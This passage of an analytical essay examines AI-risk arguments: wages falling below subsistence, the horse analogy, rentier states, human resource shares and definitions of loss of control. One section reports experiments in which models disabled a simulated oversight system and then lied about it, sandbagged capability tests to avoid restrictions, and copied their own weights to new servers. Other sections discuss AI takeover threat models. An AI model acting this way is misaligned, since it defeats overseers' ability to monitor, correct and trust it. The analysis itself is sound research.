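| 1,500 | $10,000 | $32 million | 3.1% |
| 6,300 | $5,000 | $64 million | 0.8% |

Employers keep adding machines as long as each one adds more than $5,000 of output, so they stop at 6,300. By then the economy is eight times as large, and anyone who wants a job can have one, but the pay covers only a third of the $15,000 cost of living. Pay had already fallen below that cost when there were about 600 machines.

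Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are *relatively* least bad, and so will always gain from trade. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, answers that the principle guarantees a gain but not its size. A person who can earn $5,000 is better off taking the job than refusing it, but still can't afford to eat. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for an economy with AGI, where expanding computing power makes wages converge to the value of the computing needed to do the same work.

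The fall in pay depends on capital staying fixed. If investors had quadrupled the number of factories and offices when the first 300 machines arrived, pay would have stayed at $40,000. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers need not lose in absolute terms if capital keeps up. They do lose if production also requires something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Machines and people then compete for it, its price rises, and its owners collect the gains. Housing may become less affordable even for workers whose pay still buys as much of other goods.

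Better technology pushes wages up, however, by making each hour of work more productive. Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that there is a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* illustrates how far off this might be. In its extreme scenario for 2030, pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been without AI, and grows faster in other occupations. But rising pay is only weak reassurance about the longer run. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation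 is complete.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a more distant case in which people cannot assert ownership over AI systems and the systems acquire resources for themselves. The systems would bid up the price of land and energy. The human population might then decline without anyone starving, because couples could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children. Forbidding people to sell their land and energy rights to AIs would create a kind of human "reservation", but this remedy would work only if the AIs respected the law.

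### What happened to working horses

Horses are an example of workers who became too unproductive to earn their keep in a growing economy. Clark (2006) reports in *A Farewell to Alms* that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts and canal boats, and worked in mines. The internal combustion engine then replaced them quickly, and by 1924 fewer than two million were at work. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it would have been too low to pay for the horse's feed.

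For a long time, new technology supported the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes the English canals built from about 1750, on which a horse could pull about 50 times as much as it could on a road. Some observers expected canals to put horses out of work, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, and demand for horses held steady or grew. The usual reassurance about automation is that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* notes that this argument would have applied just as well to horses.

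Horses also illustrate the zero-steering test. They never had a say in the direction of English agriculture, yet they were still harmed when farmers stopped needing them.

The analogy is much weaker as a guide to what happens after pay falls. Horses could not own a tractor, vote, strike or learn to drive. A reader commenting on *Book review* (2007), a review of Clark's book, added that horses can retrain for only a few occupations and do not object when their owners sell them to the glue factory. The reviewer agreed that the comparison was uncertain, because people's adaptability is hard to predict. The essay *What about the horses* argues that technology and capital will make people more productive, whereas horses could use neither. A commenter replied that this might hold only in the short term, because once AI outperforms people at everything, an extra human "will only get in the way".

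The comparison therefore supports the claim that pay can fall below the cost of keeping a worker alive. Whether people would then go hungry depends on their property and political rights, which would also weaken according to the usefulness argument.

### States that live on oil

The closest evidence from human societies comes from *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their revenue from resources such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite political scientists who argue that such governments can act more independently of their people, because citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would be in a similar position.

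*Position* (2026), which argues for taxes on AI, goes further. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. That claim is far too broad, since Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, schools and hospitals, and most of their citizens are not destitute. These two countries are better evidence that an unaccountable government can still provide for its people than that it will abandon them.

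These countries are limited evidence for other reasons too. Many had autocratic rulers before they had oil money, so oil may have preserved a lack of rights without having caused it. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Rentier states still need human soldiers, officials and oil workers, and foreign buyers whose economies run on human work. Kulveit and colleagues offer these states as an illustration and do not compare countries systematically. The example gives some support to the idea that governments answer less to citizens they don't tax, but much less support to the idea that people would lose the means to live.

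### Whether something else would protect people

People who own the machines do not need wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earn nothing, all the income from their work goes to owners of capital, who are human, and that governments could tax any AI that did earn. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become vastly better off, because they will have investments and other income. In the invented economy above, running 6,300 machines costs $31.5 million, which leaves $32.5 million. An equal split would give each of the 100 people $325,000. If one person owns all the capital and machines and shares nothing, the other 99 get $5,000 each.

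In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, compared future people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. By his account, though, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, which falls short of a catastrophe. He conceded that he had no decisive argument that people would eventually lose even a small income.

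The paper's authors gave a better reply in online discussion, which is that property depends on a state to enforce it. People who live entirely on savings and lose them can't fall back on earning a living, as a worker could. Duvenaud expects the pressure on human property to come after a long period of luxury, when land or power becomes scarce. He imagines a few families living happily on an acre of land while everyone else comes to see them as selfish, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

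A second criticism is that people would have AI systems to help them. Duvenaud thinks people could lose out even if every AI does exactly what its operators ask. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts this, at least for the people in charge. It argues that the leaders of the countries and companies ahead in AI could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were heading for disaster, and that there are few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. It guesses that a future in which *all* humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

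This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would be disempowered, but it weakens the restated argument much less. If a few hundred owners and officials kept their power, billions of others would still no longer be protected by being needed, and would depend on the goodwill of those few. That goodwill might be enough, since the few could feed everyone with a very small share of their resources, and some would surely want to.

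The paper's authors also replied that an AI working for a government would probably serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. Personal AI representatives might not be enough either. One of the authors imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have loyal human advocates. The advocates can't generate wealth as freely as other humans, the price of forest land keeps rising, and even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell. The author says the main question is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and is not certain of the answer.

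AI advice might also change what people want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It counts deference as disempowering only when it leads to distorted beliefs about reality or to value judgments that are not authentically the user's own. If teams of people and AIs showed such distortions and still outcompeted people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even with a person nominally in charge. This is a possible early stage of the process, but it is not evidence that institutions have stopped needing people.

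Other critics think the paper underestimates resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the paper's account, feedback loops only make things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people interpret what happens to them, form movements and fight back, sometimes before a technology has even arrived. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct support to people who lose their jobs.

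Duvenaud expects people to resist. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had no job and plenty of time to block roads, governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse, and would no longer need to keep workers free to move around. This is possible, but it assumes that governments made very rich by AI would still find repression easier than paying people enough to stay at home.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the slow pace of disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. *Position* calls for taxes on AI before governments lose their incentive to pass them. Waiting would bring better information, but a threat to strike is most effective while employers still need the workers. If usefulness protects people as much as Kulveit and colleagues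 think, the best time to secure another form of protection is while people are still useful.

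## Rewriting the harm as a smaller human share of resources

Kulveit and colleagues think that people might grow richer while AI takes over most of the economy, and that this would still be an enormous loss. We could describe that loss without mentioning control by saying that humans end up with fewer resources. But "fewer" can mean a smaller share or a smaller amount, and humans' share can fall while the amount they have rises.

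### Share and amount

Suppose people receive everything the economy produces today, and later receive 1% of an economy a thousand times as large. Their share has fallen by 99%, but they have ten times as much as before.

Growth does not always make up for a smaller share. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. These figures are assumptions in a model of share prices, not forecasts. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve and had AI agents write most of the paper.

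| | Human or household share, compared with today | Total, compared with today | Amount, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger economy | 1/100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chen's example | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Land on Earth | 1/100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last row shows why it matters which resource we measure. An economy can grow a thousandfold but the Earth's surface cannot, so people who keep 1% of the land have only 1% as much land as before. They could have ten times as many manufactured goods and still lack land to build a house on.

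How quickly the human share falls also matters. An economy growing 10% a year takes about 48 years to become a hundred times larger, and a 1% share would then equal what people have today. If their share fell to 1% in only 20 years, they would have about 7% of today's amount, and many might not live to see the recovery.

We also have to say who holds the resources. If a few families held them all, humanity's total could rise tenfold while most people owned nothing.

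### Taking resources without ruling anyone

Bales argues that AI systems with long-term, large-scale goals could take what people need without ruling anyone. They might steal resources if that is easier than producing them, and even honest purchases can leave others short when the easily accessible supply is limited.

If AI-run companies bought up a river to cool their computers, the farmers downstream could lose their crops, even though the companies had no interest in the farmers and never told them what to do. Bales adds that many systems with modest goals could together have the same effect, as locusts can strip a field although each eats little.

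The farmers are worse off than they would have been, by any standard that counts food or income. The harm depends on how much water they have left. If they had plenty, the companies could have a thousand times more with little effect on the farmers' harvest. An argument about this case is therefore about welfare or survival, with the loss of resources as the cause.

### When humans keep Earth and AI takes the galaxy

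Bales suggests two ways that humans could flourish on Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might care slightly about people, which could be enough because sparing people would require giving up so little. Or entirely selfish AIs might leave Earth alone because humans had weapons that could survive an attack and do great damage in return. The second arrangement seems less secure, since it would last only until the AIs found a way to disarm people.

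It is hard to find a living person whom this outcome harms. People on Earth have at least as much as they have today, and none of them now owns another star. Someone who hoped her descendants would settle the galaxy might be disappointed, and a view that counts unfulfilled preferences would include her disappointment. But on most views that count only people alive now, the outcome is not a catastrophe.

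This outcome looks very different to someone who values what the distant resources could have produced. The Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars. If each could support as many good lives as the Sun, then more than 99.99999999% of the galaxy's possible good lives would be around other stars. Humanity would have kept almost none of its possible future, even if life on Earth remained pleasant.

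This reasoning assumes that the value we can create always grows in proportion to resources. Bales asks whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it requires vast resources to go to moral ends whenever possible. If ten billion flourishing people are nearly as good as ten billion billion, losing the other stars makes the future only slightly worse.

The reasoning also assumes that AIs would do nothing worthwhile with the stars. An AI civilisation might contain friendship, discovery and happiness, if AIs can have such things. The table shows how the verdict changes, assuming that value is proportional to resources and that humans would have used the stars well.

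| Whose lives count | If the AI civilisation is worthless | If it is as valuable as a human one |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Little or no loss | Little or no loss |
| All humans who could have lived | Nearly everything lost | Nearly everything lost |
| All beings who could have lived | Nearly everything lost | Little or no loss |

Bostrom's definition of existential risk fits the last row best. In the passage that Bales quotes, the potential at stake is that of Earth-originating intelligent life, which would presumably include AIs built on Earth. A galaxy full of flourishing AIs might therefore not be an existential catastrophe by that definition, even if humans owned almost none of it.

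A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an online essay about who would own an AI economy, argued that a peaceful decline in the human share of resources is not necessarily bad if sophisticated AIs deserve control of the future as much as human children do. Another reader jokingly asked whether he could then have all the commenter's stuff. As the joke fairly implies, the winners' satisfaction with an outcome doesn't show that the losers should accept it, though the AIs' lives could still have value.

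Bales separates what would be fair once the AIs exist from what people should choose beforehand. In a mixed society of humans and AIs with moral status, it might be fair for the AIs to have more influence because they outnumbered the humans, but it wouldn't follow that people should create them. Similarly, a couple with ten children should feed all of them, but had no duty to have that many.

### Who would own the machines

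In the scenarios discussed so far, AIs hold the resources themselves. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, consider a future in which people own the machines, and ask which people would own them. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many tools, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. But robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income that goes to capital, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would rise towards 100%.

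Ownership of capital is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The wealthiest 1% hold 54% of the public shares that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel expect the people who save most and invest best to pull further ahead, with no rise in wages to narrow the gap. In a note introducing the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control "all the galaxies".

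In this future, humans own everything, so humanity's share of resources never falls. Measuring only that share would show no loss, even if a hundred families owned the galaxy and everyone else lived on charity.

Most people's small share might still be a large amount. Trammell and Patel allow that wages could be very high even when production no longer needs workers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing while other people owned galaxies. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, asks whether it matters who owns the robots if the robots meet every material need. But he thinks people judge their lives by comparison with others. If he is right, a falling share could make people unhappy even as they grew richer.

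In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital's share would get close to 100%. He explains that this would require either machines that replace workers perfectly in every task, or capital that keeps growing forever because returns never fall below what savers demand. A shortage of land could push returns down. So could rapid progress, because an investor whose computer chips will soon be obsolete has to earn back their cost quickly. Capital's share might then rise to 60% or 80% and stop. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme prediction, but a rise to 80% would still leave people who own no capital with a much smaller share than they have now.

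### How the human share could shrink

Other critics doubt that humans would keep owning the capital. Like Duvenaud, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, and it explains why the aristocrats missed out. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and much of the gain went to newcomers who understood them better than the landowners did. The aristocrats could not simply buy a share of every business, since many of the fastest-growing firms were new and some needed little outside money. AIs that run new businesses could have the same advantage over human investors.

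The essay's main argument is arithmetical. If the original owners lose even 1% of the economy's value to newcomers in each round of growth, they keep 99% after one round, about 98% after two, and less than 1% after 459. The author thinks existing owners historically kept less than half of the new value. If they kept half of their share in each round, they would fall below 1% after seven rounds. But if the economy also doubled each round, they would own as much as before. The author expects faster growth than that, so people could live in great abundance as their share approached zero.

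The arithmetic assumes that the AIs keep what they gain and that none of it flows back to humans, for example through taxes. A commenter also pointed out that reliably aligned AIs working for people would start the new businesses on their behalf. In the historical comparison, this would be as if many of the new industrialists had been devoted to making the aristocrats richer.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a similar split in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If AIs managed their own earnings but respected human property, a slow-growing human economy could exist alongside a booming AI one, and the human share of the total would gradually vanish. Inequality among humans might even decline. But both economies would need energy, land and minerals from the same planet, and Growiec and colleagues warn that the AIs might respond to the shortage by disregarding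 human property. The AIs would then decide how much income humans received, possibly none.

### Whether human property would last

A human fortune is worth something in these futures only if property rights endure. Mowshowitz criticises Trammell and Patel for tacitly assuming that they will, and quotes Yudkowsky, who compares asserting human property claims against a superintelligence to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

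Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the best reason to think that property might survive. He observes that the other American states could seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and that Alaskans could not stop them by force. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. AIs that owned property would have a similar reason to leave human property alone, even if human work had become useless.

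Assadi accepts that this protection would fail if one AI quickly became more powerful than everyone else, since it would have nobody to fear. It would also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property rights, or if they agreed to protect only AI-owned property. Mowshowitz takes the last possibility seriously because rulers have often seized the wealth of rich but powerless groups while respecting everyone else's. Alaskans are citizens under the same law as other Americans, so taking their property would threaten a rule that protects everyone, but AIs might find it easier to trust a rule that excluded humans. Assadi replies that AIs will probably enter the economy gradually and work in organisations that include people, which would make "AIs against humans" a less natural division.

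His proposal would protect the amount people own but somewhat reduce their share. AIs that can own property have less reason to rebel, but they can also accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, likewise propose letting AIs hold property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. When a reader asked whether capable AIs would then soon own everything, one of its authors replied that a key question is whether people keep an advantage in producing anything. Someone who cares about the amount people own could still support the proposal, but someone who cares about their share might have to oppose it.

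### Whether owning something is a form of steering

A critic might say that "resources" only brings control back under a different name, because owning something means controlling it. This is true of local control. A woman who owns a field decides whether to plant wheat or rent the land to a neighbour. *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* (Behar, 2026) points out that a shareholder can vote for directors and ask the company for information. People have this kind of control today. The woman could lose her field even if nobody had ever chosen civilisation's long-run course, so the objection that humans were never in control does not apply to her loss.

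However, legal ownership can give very little of this control. Investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* predicts that the gap will widen when the managers are AIs that think faster than the owners. Humans could then own every company but direct almost none of them. Anyone who says that people will lose "influence over resources" should therefore specify whether they mean income, legal ownership or the ability to decide how others use the resources.

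Ownership can also give people power over each other. *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* (Cordelli, 2026) summarises a "radical republican" criticism of capitalism, which holds that ownership lets some people control the labour of others. Mowshowitz, who sees nothing wrong with unequal wealth in itself, accepts that great wealth tends to become political power. This is a reason to care about shares even when everyone has plenty, but the harm would then be domination, not a lack of resources.

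The argument again depends on human control of the future if the claimed harm is that humanity will lose its chance to decide together what to do with the galaxy. The objection that humans were never in control applies fully to this claim, because humans have never made a joint decision of that kind even about the Earth. Farming, for example, spread without anyone choosing it.

Another version of the argument is that the distant stars would produce more of value if people and their descendants spread among them, even by drift and competition, than if AIs took them. This version passes the zero-steering test, but its defenders have to predict what two very different civilisations would do over millions of years. If Hanson is right that human values would change beyond recognition anyway, the difference in value could be small.

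These arguments also need a baseline in which humans reach the stars. If people could never have settled the galaxy without advanced AI, then AIs that take it don't deprive them of anything they would have had without it. People lose something only compared with a future in which they build advanced AI and still get the stars for themselves.

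## Checking whether control has returned under another name

The survival version of the second-species argument includes the claims that AIs will be able to kill most or all people and that "people will be unable to stop them". A critic could reply that this is control under another name, because being unable to stop something means not controlling it, and that humanity was never in control. Other rewritten arguments contain similar phrases. The argument from usefulness includes the assumption that nobody will be "in a position to restore the lost protection", and arguments about humans' share of resources often rely on humanity's "potential".

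To check whether a phrase brings back control of the future, a reader can spell out who could do what, and to what. "Unable to stop them" becomes "unable to switch off or defeat the AI systems that are attacking people". "Humanity will lose its say" could become "citizens will lose their votes" or "humanity will no longer choose civilisation's long-run course". The objection that humanity was never in control applies only to the last of these, which is about steering civilisation. People vote and switch off computers today, so they could lose the ability to do either. If a phrase is about steering, the reader can delete it and see whether the argument still includes a harm.

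### Being unable to stop the AI

Almost every takeover argument needs the premise that developers lose operator control, because a takeover would fail if they could switch the systems off as soon as they misbehaved. In the survival version, this premise explains how people die, and the harm is their deaths. Developers have this control over today's systems, so they could lose it.

The survival version requires only that people lack the ability to stop the AIs. It can therefore hold even though, as a critic could say, nobody has ever had operator control of a superintelligence and so nobody can lose it. Nobody has ever been able to stop a large asteroid either, and that makes asteroids more dangerous. To defeat the premise, a critic has to show that people *would* be able to stop the AIs, perhaps by monitoring them closely or by keeping them away from weapons and laboratories, and the history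 of farming has no bearing on that.

Official documents mostly use "loss of control" to mean the loss of operator control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the largest models, lists evading control as one of three routes to catastrophe. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

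| Document | What happens to control | What harm the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | None |
| EU code of practice | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |
| California's SB 53 | A model evades the control of its developer or user (one of three routes) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |

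SB 53 separates the cause from the harm most clearly. Besides a model evading its developer's control, its definition of catastrophic risk covers two other routes to harm: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A model could therefore meet the definition by helping a terrorist build a weapon exactly as asked, but escaping its developer's control would not be enough if it endangered nobody. Even if nobody has been hurt, though, a developer must tell the state within 15 days if its model deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

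The thresholds are useful because a court could apply them without deciding whether humanity ever controlled its future. But 50 deaths are far from an existential catastrophe, and "a single incident" leaves out slow harms, such as wages that fall below the cost of living over several decades. Restating Ngo's argument in SB 53's terms would produce a claim that is much easier to verify but much weaker.

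The other two documents don't include harm in their definition, so an argument that uses it must show separately that harm follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the outcomes vary in severity, and that some experts take seriously the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. "Marginalisation" needs checking too, since it could mean poverty, the loss of political rights or the loss of steering. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which uses the same definition for emergency planning, notes that an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. It describes the expected result as at least a "less than ideal" future. The present is also less than ideal, so this description alone doesn't show that the outcome would be catastrophic.

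"Control" can also change its meaning partway through a definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. It distinguishes this from *passive* loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they no longer have control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both kinds of loss in one definition.

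Suppose a city's hospitals let AI schedule every operation. The managers can still switch the system off, but if they did, patients would die while the staff relearned the work. These hospitals have lost a practical ability that hospitals have today, so the objection that people never had such control does not apply. If the complaint is that medicine as a whole has developed in a direction nobody chose, it is much closer to a complaint about steering, and a critic can fairly reply that medicine has always developed that way.

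### What tests of shutdown and oversight can show

Researchers look for early signs of active loss of control by testing whether models resist shutdown, copy themselves or evade monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored worse than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been led to believe were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to new servers.

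These experiments show that models can undermine operator control in situations that researchers set up, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems did not show these abilities consistently in deployment and could not yet combine them well enough to cause a severe loss of control. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

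If a model defeated every attempt to shut it down, that would show only that its operators had lost control of it. An argument for extinction would still need the premises that the model could kill everyone and would have reason to. The report itself says that severity depends on where people deploy a system: how important the things it interacts with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A refusal to shut down might be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but a disaster in a system that runs a power grid.

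A good test result is limited in the same way. If a model always accepts shutdown, that is some evidence against takeover, although according to the report, models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. It is hardly any evidence against Nielsen's scenario, in which a cult asks an obedient AI to design a virus. It is also little evidence against the argument from usefulness, in which companies and governments may be able to switch off their AI systems but not want to.

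### Control over one's own life

Garfinkel's first alternative to "losing control of the future" is that, if humanity handles AI badly, "even the most powerful" people will have unusually little say in their own lives or in "the world around them". He illustrates the difference with *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulation of ordinary life. He suggests that these people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but that they certainly have much less over their own lives.

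A hunter-gatherer could not foresee or prevent the rise of farming. She could still decide where to look for food, walk away from a quarrel, or leave her band for another. A person in a pod cannot even stand up. If we assume that neither of them can steer the future at all, the person in the pod has still lost freedoms that the hunter-gatherer had, so Garfinkel's version passes the zero-steering test.

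Control over one's own life is always partial, but people can still lose some of it. A critic could try to extend the objection by pointing out that nobody chooses their parents, native language or century of birth. But a prisoner has less control over her life than her sister outside, and would lose still more if the guards stopped letting her choose what to read.

People inside the simulation still seem to make choices, such as changing jobs or deciding what to have for breakfast, which complicates the example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides autonomy, the capacity for self-rule, into two parts. *Agency* is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices, and *authenticity* is having values and motives that are one's own and not the result of manipulation or deception. The pod takes away most of people's agency in the real world, and the simulation deceives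 them about what they are choosing. Someone who thinks only experiences matter might deny that they have lost anything important, but that dispute is about what makes a life go well and doesn't depend on who controlled the course of history.

Smaller losses of this kind may already be happening. The report cites a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Both results concern competence, which people need to make decisions well and carry them out. Neither comes close to showing that people are losing control of their lives as a whole, and the report calls the larger effects on society highly speculative.

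Garfinkel's wording has two weaknesses. The first is the phrase "even the most powerful". If a few hundred owners of AI companies kept complete control over their lives while everyone else lived as their servants, the most powerful humans would have lost nothing, so the outcome would not count. It would be better to say that *most* people will have much less influence over their own lives than they otherwise would have had. The second is that "the world around them" is ambiguous. It could mean a person's street and workplace, which she can influence to some extent. If it means the future of civilisation, Garfinkel's own objection applies to it.

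### What "potential" means

The word "potential" can reintroduce human control unnoticed. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity", without specifying who chooses that future. Its fuller definition adds the destruction of potential. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe solely as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines that potential, so a reader could take it to mean the futures that could happen, or only those that humans could choose.

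*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes a definition that avoids the word: an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of most expected value. The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose there are three possible futures, with invented values: a wonderful one worth 100, a mediocre one worth 10 and an empty one worth 0. Humans control nothing, and which future comes about depends on competition and luck.

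| | Wonderful (100) | Mediocre (10) | Empty (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an AI takeover | 20% | 60% | 20% | 26 |
| After an AI takeover | 1% | 19% | 80% | 2.9 |

The takeover destroys about 89% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, even though humans could not choose among the futures either before the takeover or after it.

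Whether the takeover destroys humanity's "potential" can depend on what the word means. If it means the best future that could happen, the takeover destroys none of it, because the wonderful future is still possible. If it means the best future that humans could choose, the takeover still destroys none of it in this example, because humans could never choose one. But if they could have learned to steer the future, the takeover would destroy much of it, because they would lose the chance to steer even if they had never done so before.

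Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys these definitions and concludes that, on the best understanding of "potential", losing potential is theoretically equivalent to losing expected value. If she is right, we can replace "potential" in an argument with "expected value" and test the objection again. The replacement also makes it obvious when an argument depends on human choice, because the argument can no longer use "potential" to mean both what might happen and what humans might decide.

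Greaves also asks whether we should judge a catastrophe by the chances at the time (the *ex ante* view) or by how things actually turn out (the *ex post* view). Suppose AIs take over and, against all expectation, build the wonderful future. The takeover was an existential catastrophe on the ex ante view, because it made that future so unlikely, but not on the ex post view. Arguments about AI risk are warnings, and anyone who acts on a warning has to go by the chances, so the ex ante view seems to suit these arguments better.

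In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader objected that the paper's expected-value definition depends entirely on the word "value", which is no clearer than "potential". This criticism is fair, and it shows another way that human control can be included without being named. Someone might score the wonderful future at 100 but give 40 of those points to the fact that humans chose it. A critic who thinks humans never choose their future will subtract those 40 points from both rows of the table. The takeover still destroys most of the remaining value, so the conclusion holds, but it would not hold if nearly all the value came from human choice.

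Under this definition, losing human control can also be good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pair existential risk with "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good happening. If kind and competent AIs took over and raised the chance of the wonderful future from 20% to 90%, the expected value would more than triple, even though humans would choose none of it. Anyone who still considers this a catastrophe must value human power or choice for its own sake.

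Assadi keeps the word "potential" but ties it to outcomes. He uses "value erosion" to mean the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential by competitive pressures, and he says that whether an unchosen future would count as value erosion depends on how good or bad it would be. On this approach, the fact that nobody chose a future isn't enough to show that humanity's potential has been lost.

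### If failing to reach any goal is a loss of control

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. This definition is so broad that many harms rewritten to avoid mentioning control still count as losses of control. A goal can be any state of the world that someone wants, as long as it is not "a foregone conclusion". A farmer who wants a good harvest and can usually get one is therefore in control, to that extent. If AI companies buy up the river and her crops die, she has lost control. Replacing "the farmer loses control" with "the farmer loses her crops" names the goal but still describes a loss of control in this sense.

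Losses like this are common. Chin and colleagues say that they have existed for a long time, and that people can lose control because AI disrupts their plans, even if no AI gains control. One of their examples is the payments company Klarna, which handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and it resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. But service got much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna had to start rehiring people. Klarna could presumably have switched the assistant off at any time, so it kept operator control of the AI but lost control over how well its customers were served.

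This broad definition does not undo the rewriting, which only had to make the arguments work without anyone steering civilisation. The farmer can lose her crops whether or not anyone steers it. But the definition does make "loss of control" a poor name for a catastrophe, because it also covers events as minor as a missed flight. Chin and colleagues accept that losing control doesn't always do harm. For instance, people in a building won't necessarily freeze if the thermostat breaks. They recommend always asking who has lost control, and at what level.

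They apply this to the sinking of the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened only four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably still reached New York. It opened five, and the ship sank. Some of the survivors lost their belongings and arrived late, but they achieved their more important goals of staying alive and getting to America. Well over half of the passengers died. "The passengers lost control" is true of both groups but leaves out the most important difference between them. To describe the harm properly, we have to say which goal each passenger lost, and for those who died it was staying alive, which the survival version of the argument already covers.

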